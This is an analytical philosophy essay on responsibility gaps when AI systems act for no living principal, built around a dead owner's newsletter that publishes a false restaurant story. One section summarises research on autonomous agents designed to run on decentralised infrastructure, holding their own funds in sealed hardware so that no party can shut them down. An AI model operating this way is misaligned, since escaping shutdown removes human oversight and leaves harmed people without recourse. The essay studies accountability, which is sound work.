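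| | The owner is alive | The owner is dead and no one has taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | He wants the newsletter to keep running | He wanted it years ago, and nobody has decided since |
| Benefit | He spends the subscription money | The money piles up in an account |
| Power to call it off | He can withdraw the story and stop the program | Only outsiders can, such as the hosting company |
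| Someone who must answer | The restaurateur can demand an explanation from him | Nobody has to explain on the newsletter's behalf |

If Matthias is right, the owner is not to blame for the story in either version, because he could not have predicted it. So the lack of a principal does not cause the culpability gap.

The two cases differ once the restaurateur writes to complain the next morning. The living owner then knows what his program has done and can withdraw the story. If he ignores her letter, he is to blame for leaving the story up, even if he was innocent the night before. If the owner is dead, the story can stay up for years after her complaint without anyone becoming blameworthy in this way. She could write to the hosting company, but it may not know whether the story is false, and it never agreed to check.

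It seems unfair for the living owner to keep the profits from the newsletter and leave the restaurateur with the loss. Making that money does not in itself make him guilty, but it gives him a reason to compensate her even if he did nothing wrong. In the other version nobody has profited, so nobody has this reason to pay.

The living owner should also answer for the story, as the manager of the estate agency should answer for the rotten stair. The owner can explain why he used a program to choose the news and what he will change. Even Sparrow's army could explain to the dead soldiers' relatives why it sent the weapon, although it could not say that one of its officers chose to bomb the soldiers. So the missing principal mainly widens the gaps in accountability and active responsibility.

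A system that never had a principal lacks even a past authorisation.

### When there is no one to pull the plug

The hosting company is an important safeguard in the newsletter's case because it can stop the program even if the owner is dead. Hu and Rong describe AI agents whose designers set out to remove such safeguards. These agents hold their own digital money and run on a network of computers with many separate owners.

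Hu and Rong divide the technology into six layers. The cables are at the bottom, followed by the internet's rules for routing data. The third layer is a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and no single one can alter. Above it, a marketplace pays people to lend out their computers. The agent's program runs on one of these computers, inside a sealed part of the chip that even the owner cannot look into. The agent itself is the top layer.

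They find that each party has a reason not to answer for what the agent does. The cable company is like a highway authority, which does not answer for where drivers go. People who maintain the blockchain would break its rules if they refused a valid transaction. A computer's owner cannot see what her machine is running, because the chip's manufacturer designed the chip to keep its contents hidden. The agent can't be sued or fined. Accountability, they write, "systematically evaporates as one traces the stack". They think accountability is spread across designers, infrastructure providers, those who govern the shared protocols, and economic participants, who would include buyers of digital tokens that an agent issues to fund itself.

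According to Hu and Rong, earlier writers on responsibility gaps assumed that somebody could still switch the machine off. When an AI system acts on no one's behalf, there may be no single person who can. This adds to the argument that no one is to blame, because it removes the blame that would fall on, for example, a living owner who lets his newsletter keep running when he could stop it.

But some of these excuses are weak. The computer's owner doesn't know what her machine is running because she agreed to rent it out on those terms. A landlord who rents a room to strangers and promises never to look inside may have good reasons to respect their privacy, but he has still chosen not to know what they do there.

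Hu and Rong also overlook the person who deployed the agent when, at the top layer, they ask whether the agent can be sued. Elsewhere they accept that regulators might identify and punish the people who launched a rogue agent and still be unable to stop it. Those people would be to blame even though nobody could shut the agent down. Hu and Rong also point out that agents need money and computing power, and that several parties might do together what none could do alone. If so, the people who fund and host a harmful agent share some control over it, which makes this a problem of many hands.

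### A claimed proof

In April 2026 Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claimed to have proved that accountability becomes impossible once AI systems are autonomous enough. They suppose that we want to divide responsibility for an outcome among the people and AI systems involved, and they set four conditions, or axioms, for doing so legitimately:

- Attributability: only those who made a causal difference to the outcome can have a share.
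- Foreseeability Bound: nobody's share can be greater than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one party must have a share above some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to one.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof concerns loops in which people and AI systems react to one another. In one of their examples, a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, which advises a doctor, whose findings go back to the diagnostic program. They score each AI system's autonomy from 0 to 1 by multiplying two numbers, one for how often the system acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, and one for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

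Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop. They also argue that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, where Λ is the lowest score in the loop, because each member has to predict what the autonomous systems will do. The Foreseeability Bound then limits each member's share to 1 − Λ, so the shares of all n members cannot add up to more than n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires the total to reach 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n.

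For a loop of three, the threshold is two thirds. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility. That adds up to 0.9, leaving 0.1 that nobody can bear. Better audits would not help unless they also made the systems less autonomous. With the figures Tibebu and Shemtaga chose for their medical example, Λ is only 0.175, and in a financial trading example it is 0.621, just under the threshold. They ran the model on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions, but they acknowledge that this tests only the model's internal consistency. Nobody has yet measured these quantities in real systems.

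The theorem is a poor fit for systems without a principal. Its autonomy score compares an AI system with its human supervisor, and the dead man's newsletter has no supervisor. The theorem also requires a loop that includes a human. The newsletter might be in one, because readers' clicks affect which stories it chooses. But if the program didn't use the clicks, there would be no loop and the theorem would not apply, although the restaurateur would be no better off. The axioms would even allow the program to bear all the responsibility, since Tibebu and Shemtaga let AI systems have shares of it.

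The dead owner gets no share in either case because the model takes the program's rules as given and measures only the difference each party's actions make while those rules are operating. It leaves out anyone who wrote the rules, or who set the program running and then died. That might be reasonable for studying a hospital's daily work, but the dispute about ownerless systems is over whether such people are to blame.

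The axioms also have a problem that has nothing to do with AI. Suppose a woman puts one bullet in a revolver with six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun fires and he dies. She could foresee his death with a probability of one sixth, so the Foreseeability Bound limits her to a sixth of the responsibility. Completeness then requires others to bear the remaining five sixths, although nobody else did anything wrong. Most people would say that she is fully to blame. The probability of a harm matters to whether someone should have taken the risk, but it doesn't measure how much of the blame they bear.

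Completeness also assumes that a harm creates a fixed amount of responsibility, which Bhargava and Velasquez reject. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that a weaker version, in which the shares only have to add up to some fraction of one, raises the threshold without removing it. But someone who rejects any fixed amount will not accept a smaller fixed amount either.

### Blame for the act and blame for the harm

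In a footnote, Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning buyers of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", and in a sense it is, because selling a lift is a different act from leaving an executive on the 34th floor. But if the sale was negligent, the executive can still blame the manufacturer for his missed meeting.

The argument for responsibility gaps is meant to show that nobody is to blame for certain acts, such as the lift's decision to wait elsewhere or the weapon's decision to bomb the soldiers. To show that nobody is to blame for the resulting harm, it needs a further premise, that people can be to blame for a harm only if they are to blame for the act that directly caused it.

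That premise is false. If a man hands a loaded gun to a drunk friend who is threatening to kill his neighbour, and the friend then kills the neighbour, the man is partly to blame even though the friend acted on his own decision.

Sparrow's own comparison with anti-personnel mines supports the same conclusion. A soldier who lays a mine does not know who will step on it or when, and he may be dead before anyone does. Although the mine cannot be to blame, the soldier can be if he laid it on a path that children use to get to school. Defenders of the gap could reply that a mine does what its maker intended, whereas the newsletter's owner wanted accurate news. He is more like someone who keeps a dog without knowing its temper, and whose blame for a bite depends on what precautions he took.

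Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to deploy a weapon when nobody can be held responsible for its killings. If he is right, an officer who understands this and deploys one anyway has done wrong and can be blamed.

The argument is strongest when everyone who built and launched the system took reasonable care and the risk was worth taking. Then no one is to blame for the launch or for what followed. Critics who trace blame back to earlier choices think such cases are rare or never occur. In the newsletter's case, the argument shows at most that no one is to blame for the choice of that story. It leaves open whether the owner was wrong to run a program that could publish unchecked stories long after he had lost the power to stop it.

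### Whether a gap would be a bad thing

Danaher argued in 2016 that robots could create what he called a retribution gap. When someone suffers serious harm, people want to punish whoever caused it, but if a robot caused it, there may be nobody who deserves punishment. Insurance can cover a financial loss, but it doesn't satisfy the wish to punish. One danger is that people will find a scapegoat, such as a junior technician who happened to be on duty.

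The frustrated wish to punish may not itself be a problem. If nobody deserves punishment, it is better that nobody receives it, and people who want it anyway may have to be disappointed. In 2022, the philosopher Peter Königs questioned whether responsibility gaps are worth worrying about. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this the deflationist position, which holds that existing institutions can deal with whatever uncertainty remains.

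This argument is more persuasive for the lift than for the newsletter. The lift's owner can buy insurance, and an inspector can order him to have the lift repaired. When a system has no owner, nobody is there to renew the insurance or carry out the order. Victims can also lose things that have little to do with revenge. *Responsibility Gaps* mentions compensation, apologies and explanations, and the restaurateur could reasonably want all three without wanting anyone to suffer.

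In a later paper (2022), Danaher argued that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic, in that whatever a person does, she will fail someone who had a claim on her. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may feel guilty for the rest of her life, however well she chooses. If the hospital lets a machine decide and accepts that no one is to blame for the result, it spares her that guilt. But the family of the patient who doesn't get the ventilator will then have no person to ask why.

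Danaher's argument works only if someone would otherwise have had to make the choice. The hospital hands over a decision that its doctors would have had to make, and it can take the decision back if the machine chooses badly. No one faced a painful choice about whether to publish the newsletter's false story about a restaurant, so sending it spared no one that choice.

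## The view that some human is always responsible

Several philosophers think that when an AI system acting on no one's behalf causes harm, at least one of the people who built it, released it or kept it running is responsible, even though the machine made the harmful choice. In the restaurateur's case, they think the right question is why anyone set up a newsletter that would keep publishing after its creator could no longer correct it. She may want to know this too, and may not care how the program chose the false story. These philosophers disagree about which people are responsible, and about whether being responsible means being to blame.

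### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A man with epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) uses this case to show that someone can be responsible for a harm he could not control when it happened. The driver knew he might have a seizure, could weigh that risk against his wish to drive, and got into the car. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning "tracing" because it traces blame for a harm back to an earlier choice that made the harm possible.

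If losing control of a machine were enough to excuse its users, as the argument for a responsibility gap assumes, losing control of a car would also excuse the driver. Lauwaert and Oimann also imagine an officer who gives a child soldier a gun. The child kills civilians, and most people would blame the officer, even though he did not control where the child aimed.

The officer also doesn't need to have foreseen which civilians would die to be responsible. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon can't predict when or where it will make a mistake, but he knows, or should know, that it might kill civilians. The same reasoning applies to the newsletter. Its owner could not have predicted a false story about this restaurant, but a program that collects articles from the web without checking them is likely to pass on a false one eventually, and false stories can ruin businesses.

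Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there may still be a gap if nobody could have foreseen the harm, so they don't claim that someone is responsible in every case. They also think the most obvious person to blame is the user, and the newsletter no longer has one. But tracing considers past actions, so a former user can be blamed. The owner probably did nothing wrong by starting the program, since he could watch and correct it then. His mistake, if he made one, was to let it run for years without arranging for it to stop when he died. He can't be excused on the grounds that his death was unforeseeable, because everyone knows they will die.

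Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, bases her version of tracing on delegation. A boss who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting gives up control over how the assistant does it, and Porter thinks it would be strange if giving up control were itself an excuse. In delegation, she says, the principal starts the task, the proxy carries it out in the principal's place, and the principal authorises this. Starting something isn't enough to make someone responsible for what follows. If I organise a cricket match and the ball knocks out a fielder, I'm not responsible for his injury. But if I send a proxy to act in my place, others can judge me for what it does as if I had done it myself.

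In one of Porter's examples, Jacinta is riding in a self-driving car when it hits a child. Porter uses "principal" more widely than usual and finds principals at three levels. Jacinta handed over the driving, regulators approved the car for the road, and engineers set the limits within which it drives. A scientist whose discovery the engineers used is not a principal, because she did not prepare the car for this task.

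All these principals must justify their decisions, but that alone doesn't make them blameworthy. Porter says they avoid blame only if they took reasonable care, considered whether the risks fell fairly on those exposed to them, and had a purpose good enough to justify the risk. Sending a robot to clear a minefield might pass this test, but a trip to the supermarket would not, because its purpose is morally neutral.

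Porter's test seems too strict. People put others at risk for morally neutral reasons whenever they drive to the cinema, and we don't usually blame a careful driver for an accident she could not have foreseen. Porter demands more because an autonomous system can behave in surprising ways when nobody can intervene. But if the car drives more safely than Jacinta does, it is hard to see why she should be more to blame for using it than for driving herself. If the newsletter's owner ran it only for the money, he would be to blame under Porter's test however careful he was. Under the more ordinary test of reasonable care, that would depend on what precautions he took.

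The owner's death also makes it harder to call the program his proxy, since he no longer has a role in the business for it to fill. One could therefore deny that he published the false story through the program. The comparison with the epileptic driver avoids this problem because it only requires the owner to have made a careless choice while he was alive.

### Many people who must answer

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) says that too many people are usually responsible when an AI system causes harm, which he calls abundance. He means that they have to answer for the harm, as the estate agency's manager had to answer for the rotten stair, whether or not she did anything wrong.

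On Kiener's account, a person must answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. He illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but if he told the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, they would have a further reason to be angry. He owes them an explanation, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. Kiener thinks the driver owes it even if the parents already know he took every precaution, because they are entitled to hear it from him.

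To explain why, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. If a father had good reason to take his children to the beach today but couldn't, he should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, the lorry driver had a duty to guard against hitting people, and now that he has hit someone, answering to the parents is part of the next best thing he can do. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases and doesn't claim to have proved it.

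If the lorry drives itself, the engineers, testers, regulators and users may all have contributed to the accident, and each had some duty to prevent accidents. Kiener concludes that they must all answer for it. He excludes people whose mistakes made no difference. Suppose a user's settings make a car speed up and crash, and a faulty backup system would have done the same a moment later. Only the user must answer for the crash, because the backup never activated.

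Kiener admits that abundance creates a dilemma, because victims can't question hundreds of people, but picking out a few arbitrarily would be unfair. He suggests that someone could volunteer, and accepting her offer wouldn't wrong her because she was already answerable. That could work for a car company that cares about its reputation. The people connected to the dead man's newsletter have less reason to come forward, and most of them have never heard of it.

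His theory contradicts Matthias and Sparrow less directly than it may seem to. They were mainly concerned with blame and punishment, and Kiener agrees that everyone who must answer for a harm may be blameless. He replies that once people reliably answer for the harm they help to cause, it is unclear what blame would add, unless their answers reveal that someone was at fault. The relatives of Sparrow's dead soldiers might hear twenty honest explanations and still think that someone should stand trial.

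### Owning what one has made

At a family dinner, a child loses his temper and pours hot gravy into his cousin's lap. We expect his parents to apologise, check that the cousin isn't hurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, we would think they had misunderstood what it is to be a parent. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, calls this vicarious responsibility, which means being responsible in some way for what another person or thing does. The parents aren't to blame for the gravy, but they should take on some of the duties that a blameworthy person would have.

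Goetze explains such cases by what he calls moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and that of someone or something else begins. Parents have shaped the child who loses his temper, as owners have shaped the dog that bites. An AI system's developers choose its training data, set its goals and decide when training is finished, so it is hard to separate its behaviour from their decisions, even when they did not intend what it does. If it harms someone, Goetze thinks they should apologise, explain what happened, try to make amends and change the system. They can also take some credit if it does good.

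According to Goetze, entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, and only strong entanglements create obligations. A parent must therefore do something about the gravy, while a citizen whose country commits a war crime may only have some reason to apologise for it.

This makes duties to victims depend on the wrong thing. Suppose two engineers did the same work on a system that injures someone, and one sees engineering as her vocation while the other works only for the salary. The injured person has an equally good claim to an explanation from both. Goetze also singles out computing professionals because they are in the best position to anticipate harm and correct the system, and this reason avoids the problem. But when a program has outlived its owner, the people who built it may not be the ones who could correct it.

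### Freedom on loan

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke argue in *Responsibility Before Freedom* (2023) that a person's right to act without interference depends on their duty to respect the same right in others. People who violate others' rights forfeit some of their own, which is why the state may send them to prison. A machine can't recognise anyone's rights or be a proper target of blame, so in their view it has no right to act freely. But its user has that right and can lend it to the machine. A self-driving car may use the road because its passenger may, and the passenger is responsible for what it does there.

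She answers only in a limited sense if she meant no harm and wasn't careless. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke compare her to a passer-by who helps an old man load a couch into his car and then learns the man was stealing it. The helper did not commit the theft, but he has to answer for his part in it. If the machine caused harm because its manufacturer was negligent, they hold the manufacturer responsible.

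Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke deny that knowing about a risk is enough to make someone responsible for what follows. They argue that a tourist who knows he might be mugged isn't responsible if it happens. That is right, but the tourist risked only his own safety, and the mugger is to blame. The man with epilepsy put a cyclist at risk, and nobody else was to blame for the crash. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke have a stronger objection to spreading responsibility over many people. They warn that if everyone is responsible, we may end up holding no one accountable, and Kiener's dilemma suggests how that could happen.

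Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke don't discuss machines that have no user. If a machine's right to act is on loan from its user, the loan presumably ends when the user dies, because the dead have no freedom of action to lend. A machine that never had a user would never have had this right. On this reasoning, the newsletter has had no right to run since its owner died, and the hosting company could switch it off without violating anyone's freedom.

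This shows that people may stop the newsletter, but not who is to blame for what it did before then. The theory holds the user responsible, and there is no user. One could add that whoever lends a machine his freedom must make sure it stops when the loan ends, just as someone with a bonfire permit should put the fire out before the permit expires. That seems right, but it again traces the harm to an earlier choice. Alternatively, someone who knowingly takes over the machine, as the owner's daughter might, could become its new user.

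### One harm and a thousand contributors

*Who Is Responsible* argues against dividing responsibility for a harm among the people who contributed to it. Its example is a short story by Shirley Jackson in which a village of about 300 people stones a victim to death. If the blame were divided equally, each villager would bear one three-hundredth of it, and no one would seem to be responsible for the murder. Anyone planning a murder could then reduce his guilt to almost nothing by recruiting enough helpers.

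In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit attacked this way of counting, which he called the "share of the total" view. Philosophy Now retells his two rescue missions. In the first, three others and I can save 100 people, but all 100 will die if any of us stays away. I could instead save 50 people elsewhere on my own. My share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, so the view implies that I should save the 50. But then 100 people die whom I could have helped to save. In the second, I join as a fifth rescuer when four are enough. My share is 20 lives, although my joining saves nobody. If I could save ten people elsewhere, I should go there instead.

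We can make the same mistake about harms. Suppose 1,000 people run a newsletter together, and a rival bribes them all to damage the restaurant, which loses £300,000. They might cause this loss in three ways.

| What the 1,000 people do | Each person's share of the total | Difference that each person makes |
|---|---|---|
| They publish a false story, which requires all 1,000 to vote for it | £300 | £300,000 |
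| They publish it by a vote that requires only 501, and all 1,000 vote for it | £300 | Nothing |
| Each of them drives away a different customer, who would have spent £300 | £300 | £300 |

When the vote has to be unanimous, any one of the 1,000 could have saved the restaurant by voting no. It would be absurd to treat her as though she had done only £300 of damage. If the group added 9,000 members and needed their votes too, her share would fall to £30, yet she could still have prevented the whole loss. Her share matches the difference she makes only when each person drives away one customer.

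The majority vote is harder because no single voter made any difference. If that were all we considered, we would have to excuse all 1,000. Parfit's original answer was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. In his best-known example, which McMahan (2021) restates in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, a thousand torturers each add an imperceptible amount to the suffering they inflict together. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that Parfit presupposed an easy, practical way to get from the total effects of a set of acts to responsibility for each act.

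Parfit later rejected his own answer. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. His argument against shares still holds, because in both rescue missions we only have to ask what difference one person makes.

He was discussing which acts are right, whereas blame depends more on what people knew and intended. Each voter took a bribe to help ruin a business. If she didn't know how the others would vote, then for all she knew her vote would decide the matter. She deserves no credit for the fact that it didn't. Kiener makes a related point using the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's distinction between being fully responsible and being solely responsible. Other people's wrongdoing doesn't give anyone an excuse. Kiener also distinguishes causing part of a harm from partly causing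 it. If it takes two assassins' bullets to kill a man, each assassin has partly caused his death, but neither has caused a part of it.

So a person's blame doesn't shrink just because there are more contributors, though it can still be very small for some of them. A volunteer who once fixed a fault in some free software for sending emails is not to blame if the dead man's newsletter later uses it to send a false story. She is innocent because of what she did and what she knew, and would be equally innocent if she were the only volunteer. Each person's share of the compensation can shrink as contributors are added, since 1,000 payments of £300 would cover the restaurant's loss in full.

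### The people around the dead man's newsletter

None of these philosophers discusses a system that keeps running after its owner dies, so we have to apply their views ourselves. Suppose the owner built the newsletter with a commercial language model and free open-source code, and his daughter inherited his property without knowing the newsletter existed. The people who trade with it are its subscribers and advertisers.

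| | Control | Knowledge | Able to answer now | Tracing | Abundance | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead creator | Full until he died | Should have foreseen false stories | No | To blame if he carelessly made no plan for it to stop | Would have to answer if he were alive | Strong, but he can't act on it |
| Heirs | None until they find it | None until they find it | Yes, but only about him | Not to blame unless they find it and let it run | Need not answer, because they contributed nothing | Weak |
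| Model developer | Over the model, and perhaps over access to it | Knew that the model could make mistakes, but not about this use | Yes | To blame only if careless | Must answer | Fairly strong |
| Open-source contributors | Over their own code | Very little | Those whom she can find | Almost never to blame | Doubtful | Weak |
| Server host | Can switch it off | None before her complaint | Yes | To blame only for ignoring clear evidence | Doubtful before her complaint, likely afterwards | Weak |
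| Those who trade with it | Can stop paying | Usually none | Yes | To blame only if they knowingly keep it going | Usually need not answer | Very weak |

The developer's power over the newsletter depends on where the language model runs. If it runs on the developer's computers, the developer can cut the newsletter off. If the owner downloaded a copy, the developer may have no more power over the newsletter than the restaurateur has. On Porter's account, a developer that prepares a model so that customers can delegate tasks to it is more like the car's engineers than the scientist whose discovery they used. The developer therefore has to justify its decisions, but it wasn't necessarily careless.

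The hosting company contributes to the harm, because the newsletter couldn't run without a server. On Kiener's account, whether the company must answer for that harm depends on its duties. We don't expect a hosting company to read its customers' newsletters, but we might expect it to deal with complaints. If the restaurateur sends it a health inspector's report showing that nobody was poisoned, the company can no longer say it had no way to judge the story. It would still not be to blame for what happened before she wrote.

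Subscribers keep the newsletter running by paying for it, although no single subscription makes much difference. They usually have an excuse, because they think they are paying for news. An advertiser who knows the stories are false and stays because they attract readers does not have that excuse.

### When the person to blame is dead

The person in this table most likely to be at fault is also the only one who can't answer for what happened, because that person is dead. Critics may say that always holding some human responsible is of little use if that human can be dead.

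But people can be to blame after they die. If a man sets fire to a house and dies of a heart attack before the police reach him, the family inside can still blame him. In the newsletter's case, the harm came after the owner's death, but a soldier who lays a mine on the path to a school is also to blame if it goes off after he has died. Tracing therefore still applies after the owner's death, although the person it identifies can't apologise to the restaurateur or correct the story.

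His death is a more serious problem for Kiener, who thinks of responsibility as a relation between someone who can demand an answer and someone who owes one. A dead man can't owe her an answer. The developer can answer for the model and the host for the server, but neither can say why he let the newsletter run as he did. His letters might explain it to her, but Kiener wants more than information. The parents of the dead child, for example, want the driver to acknowledge his part in the accident.

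Entanglement offers her a little more. Goetze gives the example of someone who apologises for a bigoted relative despite having done nothing wrong. By extension, the owner's daughter could apologise for the false story, describe her father's plans for the newsletter as far as she knows them, and ask the host to take it down. If she has inherited the newsletter's earnings, she also has a good reason to use them to compensate the restaurateur. But her entanglement with a program she had never heard of is surely weak, so we might think well of her for helping without thinking she had to.

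### What remote contributors could foresee

Tracing responsibility back to a person works best when one person releases a dangerous system and the harm soon follows. It is harder when the system uses code from hundreds of strangers and runs for years, because the contributors can say they had no idea it would ruin a restaurant.

Lauwaert and Oimann can reply that people only need to foresee the kind of harm. This is a good reply against the owner, because anyone who publishes news knows that false news can hurt people. It is less convincing against the volunteer who fixed the email software. She knew that people could use it to send false stories, but only in the way a paper manufacturer knows that people can print libels on its paper. If that counts as foresight, almost everyone who makes anything useful is responsible for almost everything people do with it. Lauwaert and Oimann's concession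 seems to apply to her, so she isn't to blame. If the owner was careless, there is still no responsibility gap, because one blameworthy person is enough to prevent it.

Kiener's view may face the same problem. He thinks someone can have to answer for a harm she couldn't foresee, but she must also have had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. It is hard to see how she could have had that duty if she had no reason to think about that kind of harm. Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing and using AI shares a general duty to guard against the risks normally associated with it. That is plausible for people who work on a self-driving car, because they all know it will share the road with pedestrians, but the volunteer who fixed the email software may not have been working on AI. If she had no such duty, the abundance is smaller than it first appears, and few people may have to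 answer for the newsletter.

The same difficulty grows with each step away from a human choice. If one program writes another, which writes a third, the person who wrote the first may have had no idea what the third would do. A defender of tracing can say that releasing a program that could reproduce without limit was reckless. This is often a good answer, but it fails if the programmer took every reasonable precaution and had good reason to think the program would never write another.

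### Small faults and large harms

Suppose the owner was careless, but only in the way many people are. He meant to add the rule that would have shut the newsletter down once he stopped logging in, but kept putting it off. Though the fault was minor, the restaurateur lost her business because of it, and a false story about a medicine might have killed someone. Blaming him for a minor fault may seem an inadequate response to so large a harm, and critics may say that a gap in responsibility remains.

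The problem gets sharper if we add a second owner who put off the same rule in the same way. He also died, but his newsletter ran out of money before it hurt anyone. The two men were equally careless, so it seems unfair to blame one much more than the other for something that happened after both were dead.

Porter replies to such cases with another of Zimmerman's distinctions, between how much someone is to blame and how many things he is to blame for. Both owners are to blame for their carelessness, and the first is also to blame for the closure of the restaurant. But the first isn't a worse man, and he doesn't deserve a harsher judgement. This explains how the restaurateur can rightly blame him for the loss of her business, even though she must admit that his fault was a common one.

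She may still feel that this is too little. Kiener and Goetze can say that blame was never meant to be the only response, because explanations, apologies and amends can be in proportion to her loss even if the blame is not. A living owner who had been slightly careless could spend months helping her reopen. But the owner is dead, so that help would have to come from people even less at fault than he was. The more we ask of them, the more they can object that they are being made to make up for his mistake.

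## The view that the AI system itself can be responsible

If the newsletter's owner is dead and the people around it did little or nothing wrong, the restaurateur might consider blaming the program, which picked the false story and sent it out. People often blame companies, which aren't human beings either, though many would find it silly to blame a program. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that companies and AI systems are alike in the respects that matter here. He thinks some companies are already responsible for what they do, and that AI systems could be too if they had the right capacities.

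### Companies as a kind of artificial intelligence

List starts by defining an agent as something that has a picture of how things are, a goal, and the ability to act on that picture in pursuit of the goal. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. A firm can fit this definition too. Economists explain what a firm does by treating it as something that pursues profit based on what it knows, and List thinks they need this kind of explanation. He says that if our best explanation of a thing's behaviour has to credit it with a property, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has the property, which is also why we believe in gravity. Villagers who cooperate to dig a well don't form an agent in this sense, because we can explain the well by what each of them wanted.

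AI systems can pass the same test, since treating the program as pursuing clicks helps predict tomorrow's newsletter. List suggests that a company is a kind of AI system, with social instead of electronic hardware. Corporate responsibility would then already be an example of AI responsibility. But this is partly a matter of labels, because someone who thinks a company can be to blame only because it has people in it won't change her mind if those people are called hardware.

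Being an agent isn't enough for blame. A fox that takes a hen has a goal and acts on it, but nobody thinks it did wrong. List doesn't think we can call an AI system responsible merely because nobody else is. A hurricane may do enormous damage for which humans bear little blame, but that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. An AI system has to meet the conditions for responsibility itself, whether or not blaming it would close a responsibility gap.

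List also denies that humans must be responsible for whatever a system does just because humans made it. Parents shape their children, but we don't normally hold them responsible for what the children do as adults. He thinks people are responsible for an AI system's actions only to the extent that they operated, authorised or designed it. He doesn't accept Matthias's claim that unpredictability by itself excuses them, but he thinks the system might do harm even if they were all careful. He adds that evolutionary computing, in which programs develop by variation and selection in an artificial environment, might one day produce systems with no human designer or operator.

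### What List requires

List sets three conditions for being a responsible agent:

- Moral agency: it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make such judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- Control: it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

Most accounts of responsibility require knowledge and control in some form. The moral agency condition is the one that rules out the fox. List uses Pettit's word "conversable" to explain what moral agency looks like in something other than a human. We can argue with a conversable agent about right and wrong, and it can give us reasons and change what it does when ours are better. List thinks a well-organised company can be conversable, since many have ethics committees and compliance departments. He sees no reason in principle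 why electronic hardware should prevent a machine from being conversable too.

List thinks a company or a machine could be responsible without being conscious, though he thinks consciousness matters to whether something has moral rights of its own.

### Moral machines or human stand-ins

List did not claim that any AI system met his conditions. He proposed that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings, such as medicine, finance and war, only if the system itself qualifies as a responsible agent or a legal representative takes full responsibility for it. Otherwise, people could hand risky decisions to a machine and then say that "the algorithm did it".

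He describes two ways to build a moral machine. Engineers could write moral rules into the program, or they could train it on examples, as programs learn to read X-rays from images labelled with diagnoses. Rules are easier to check in advance, but moral philosophers have never managed to write a complete set. A self-driving car may have to choose between hitting a child and swerving into a parked vehicle, and no list could cover every such situation. Training may come closer to human judgement, but it is harder to be sure beforehand what the system has learned.

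Where nobody can build such a machine, List falls back on strict liability, which makes owners or operators pay for the harm even if they were not at fault. He also endorses Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal that robots carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct how a machine reached a decision. This would have helped the restaurateur find out how the story got through, but there would still have been no one to hold responsible for it.

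In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, Michael Da Silva rejects both of List's alternatives. He thinks requiring machines to be moral would keep too many useful ones out of use. Doctors often misdiagnose patients, and a diagnostic program might do much better without understanding right and wrong. A regulator can test how well the program performs and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, so he sees no need to wait until it can reason about ethics.

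Da Silva objects that transferring liability places it on someone who, by List's own account, is not fully responsible. Choosing the developer, the hospital or the doctor just so that somebody is liable looks unfair, especially when the harm is as great as that of a mistaken military strike. A company's directors have at least agreed to their role and are part of the company, but nobody has that relation to an AI system. For medical AI, Da Silva suggests no-fault insurance instead, so that injured patients receive money without anyone being blamed.

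One could answer that it is fair to ask people who want to run a risky machine to accept liability as a condition of permission. Da Silva replies that the most plausible party to accept it is the company behind the machine, in which case we are applying ordinary corporate responsibility and have learned nothing specific to AI. Da Silva seems right, though List could accept this, since he wants somebody to be liable. Da Silva's argument from fairness is less convincing where the person who pays is also the one who profits. For example, a man who keeps a tiger may have to pay for the harm it does even if he built an excellent cage.

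Neither alternative would help the restaurateur much. List lets society decide what counts as high stakes, and a rule written for drones and diagnosis would probably not have covered a newsletter. If it had, the owner would have needed a representative who could outlive him, such as an insurer or a trust company. Without one, there is nobody liability could pass to. Da Silva (2024) later proposed in *When to fill responsibility gaps* that a gap is worth filling only if, among other things, there are reasons to call on a specifiable person to address the harm. The restaurateur suffered a serious harm that someone could repair, but there is no obvious person to call on.

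### Who does the judging inside a company

List's conditions do not mention human members, but it is unclear whether a company could meet them without any. Suppose a publishing company had printed the false story and the restaurateur complained. Someone there would read her letter, see that the story had ruined an innocent woman and take it to the board, which would follow the company's policy on corrections. The policy belongs to the company and may be stricter than anything the staff would choose for themselves, but it would be useless if nobody who read the letter understood why a false accusation matters.

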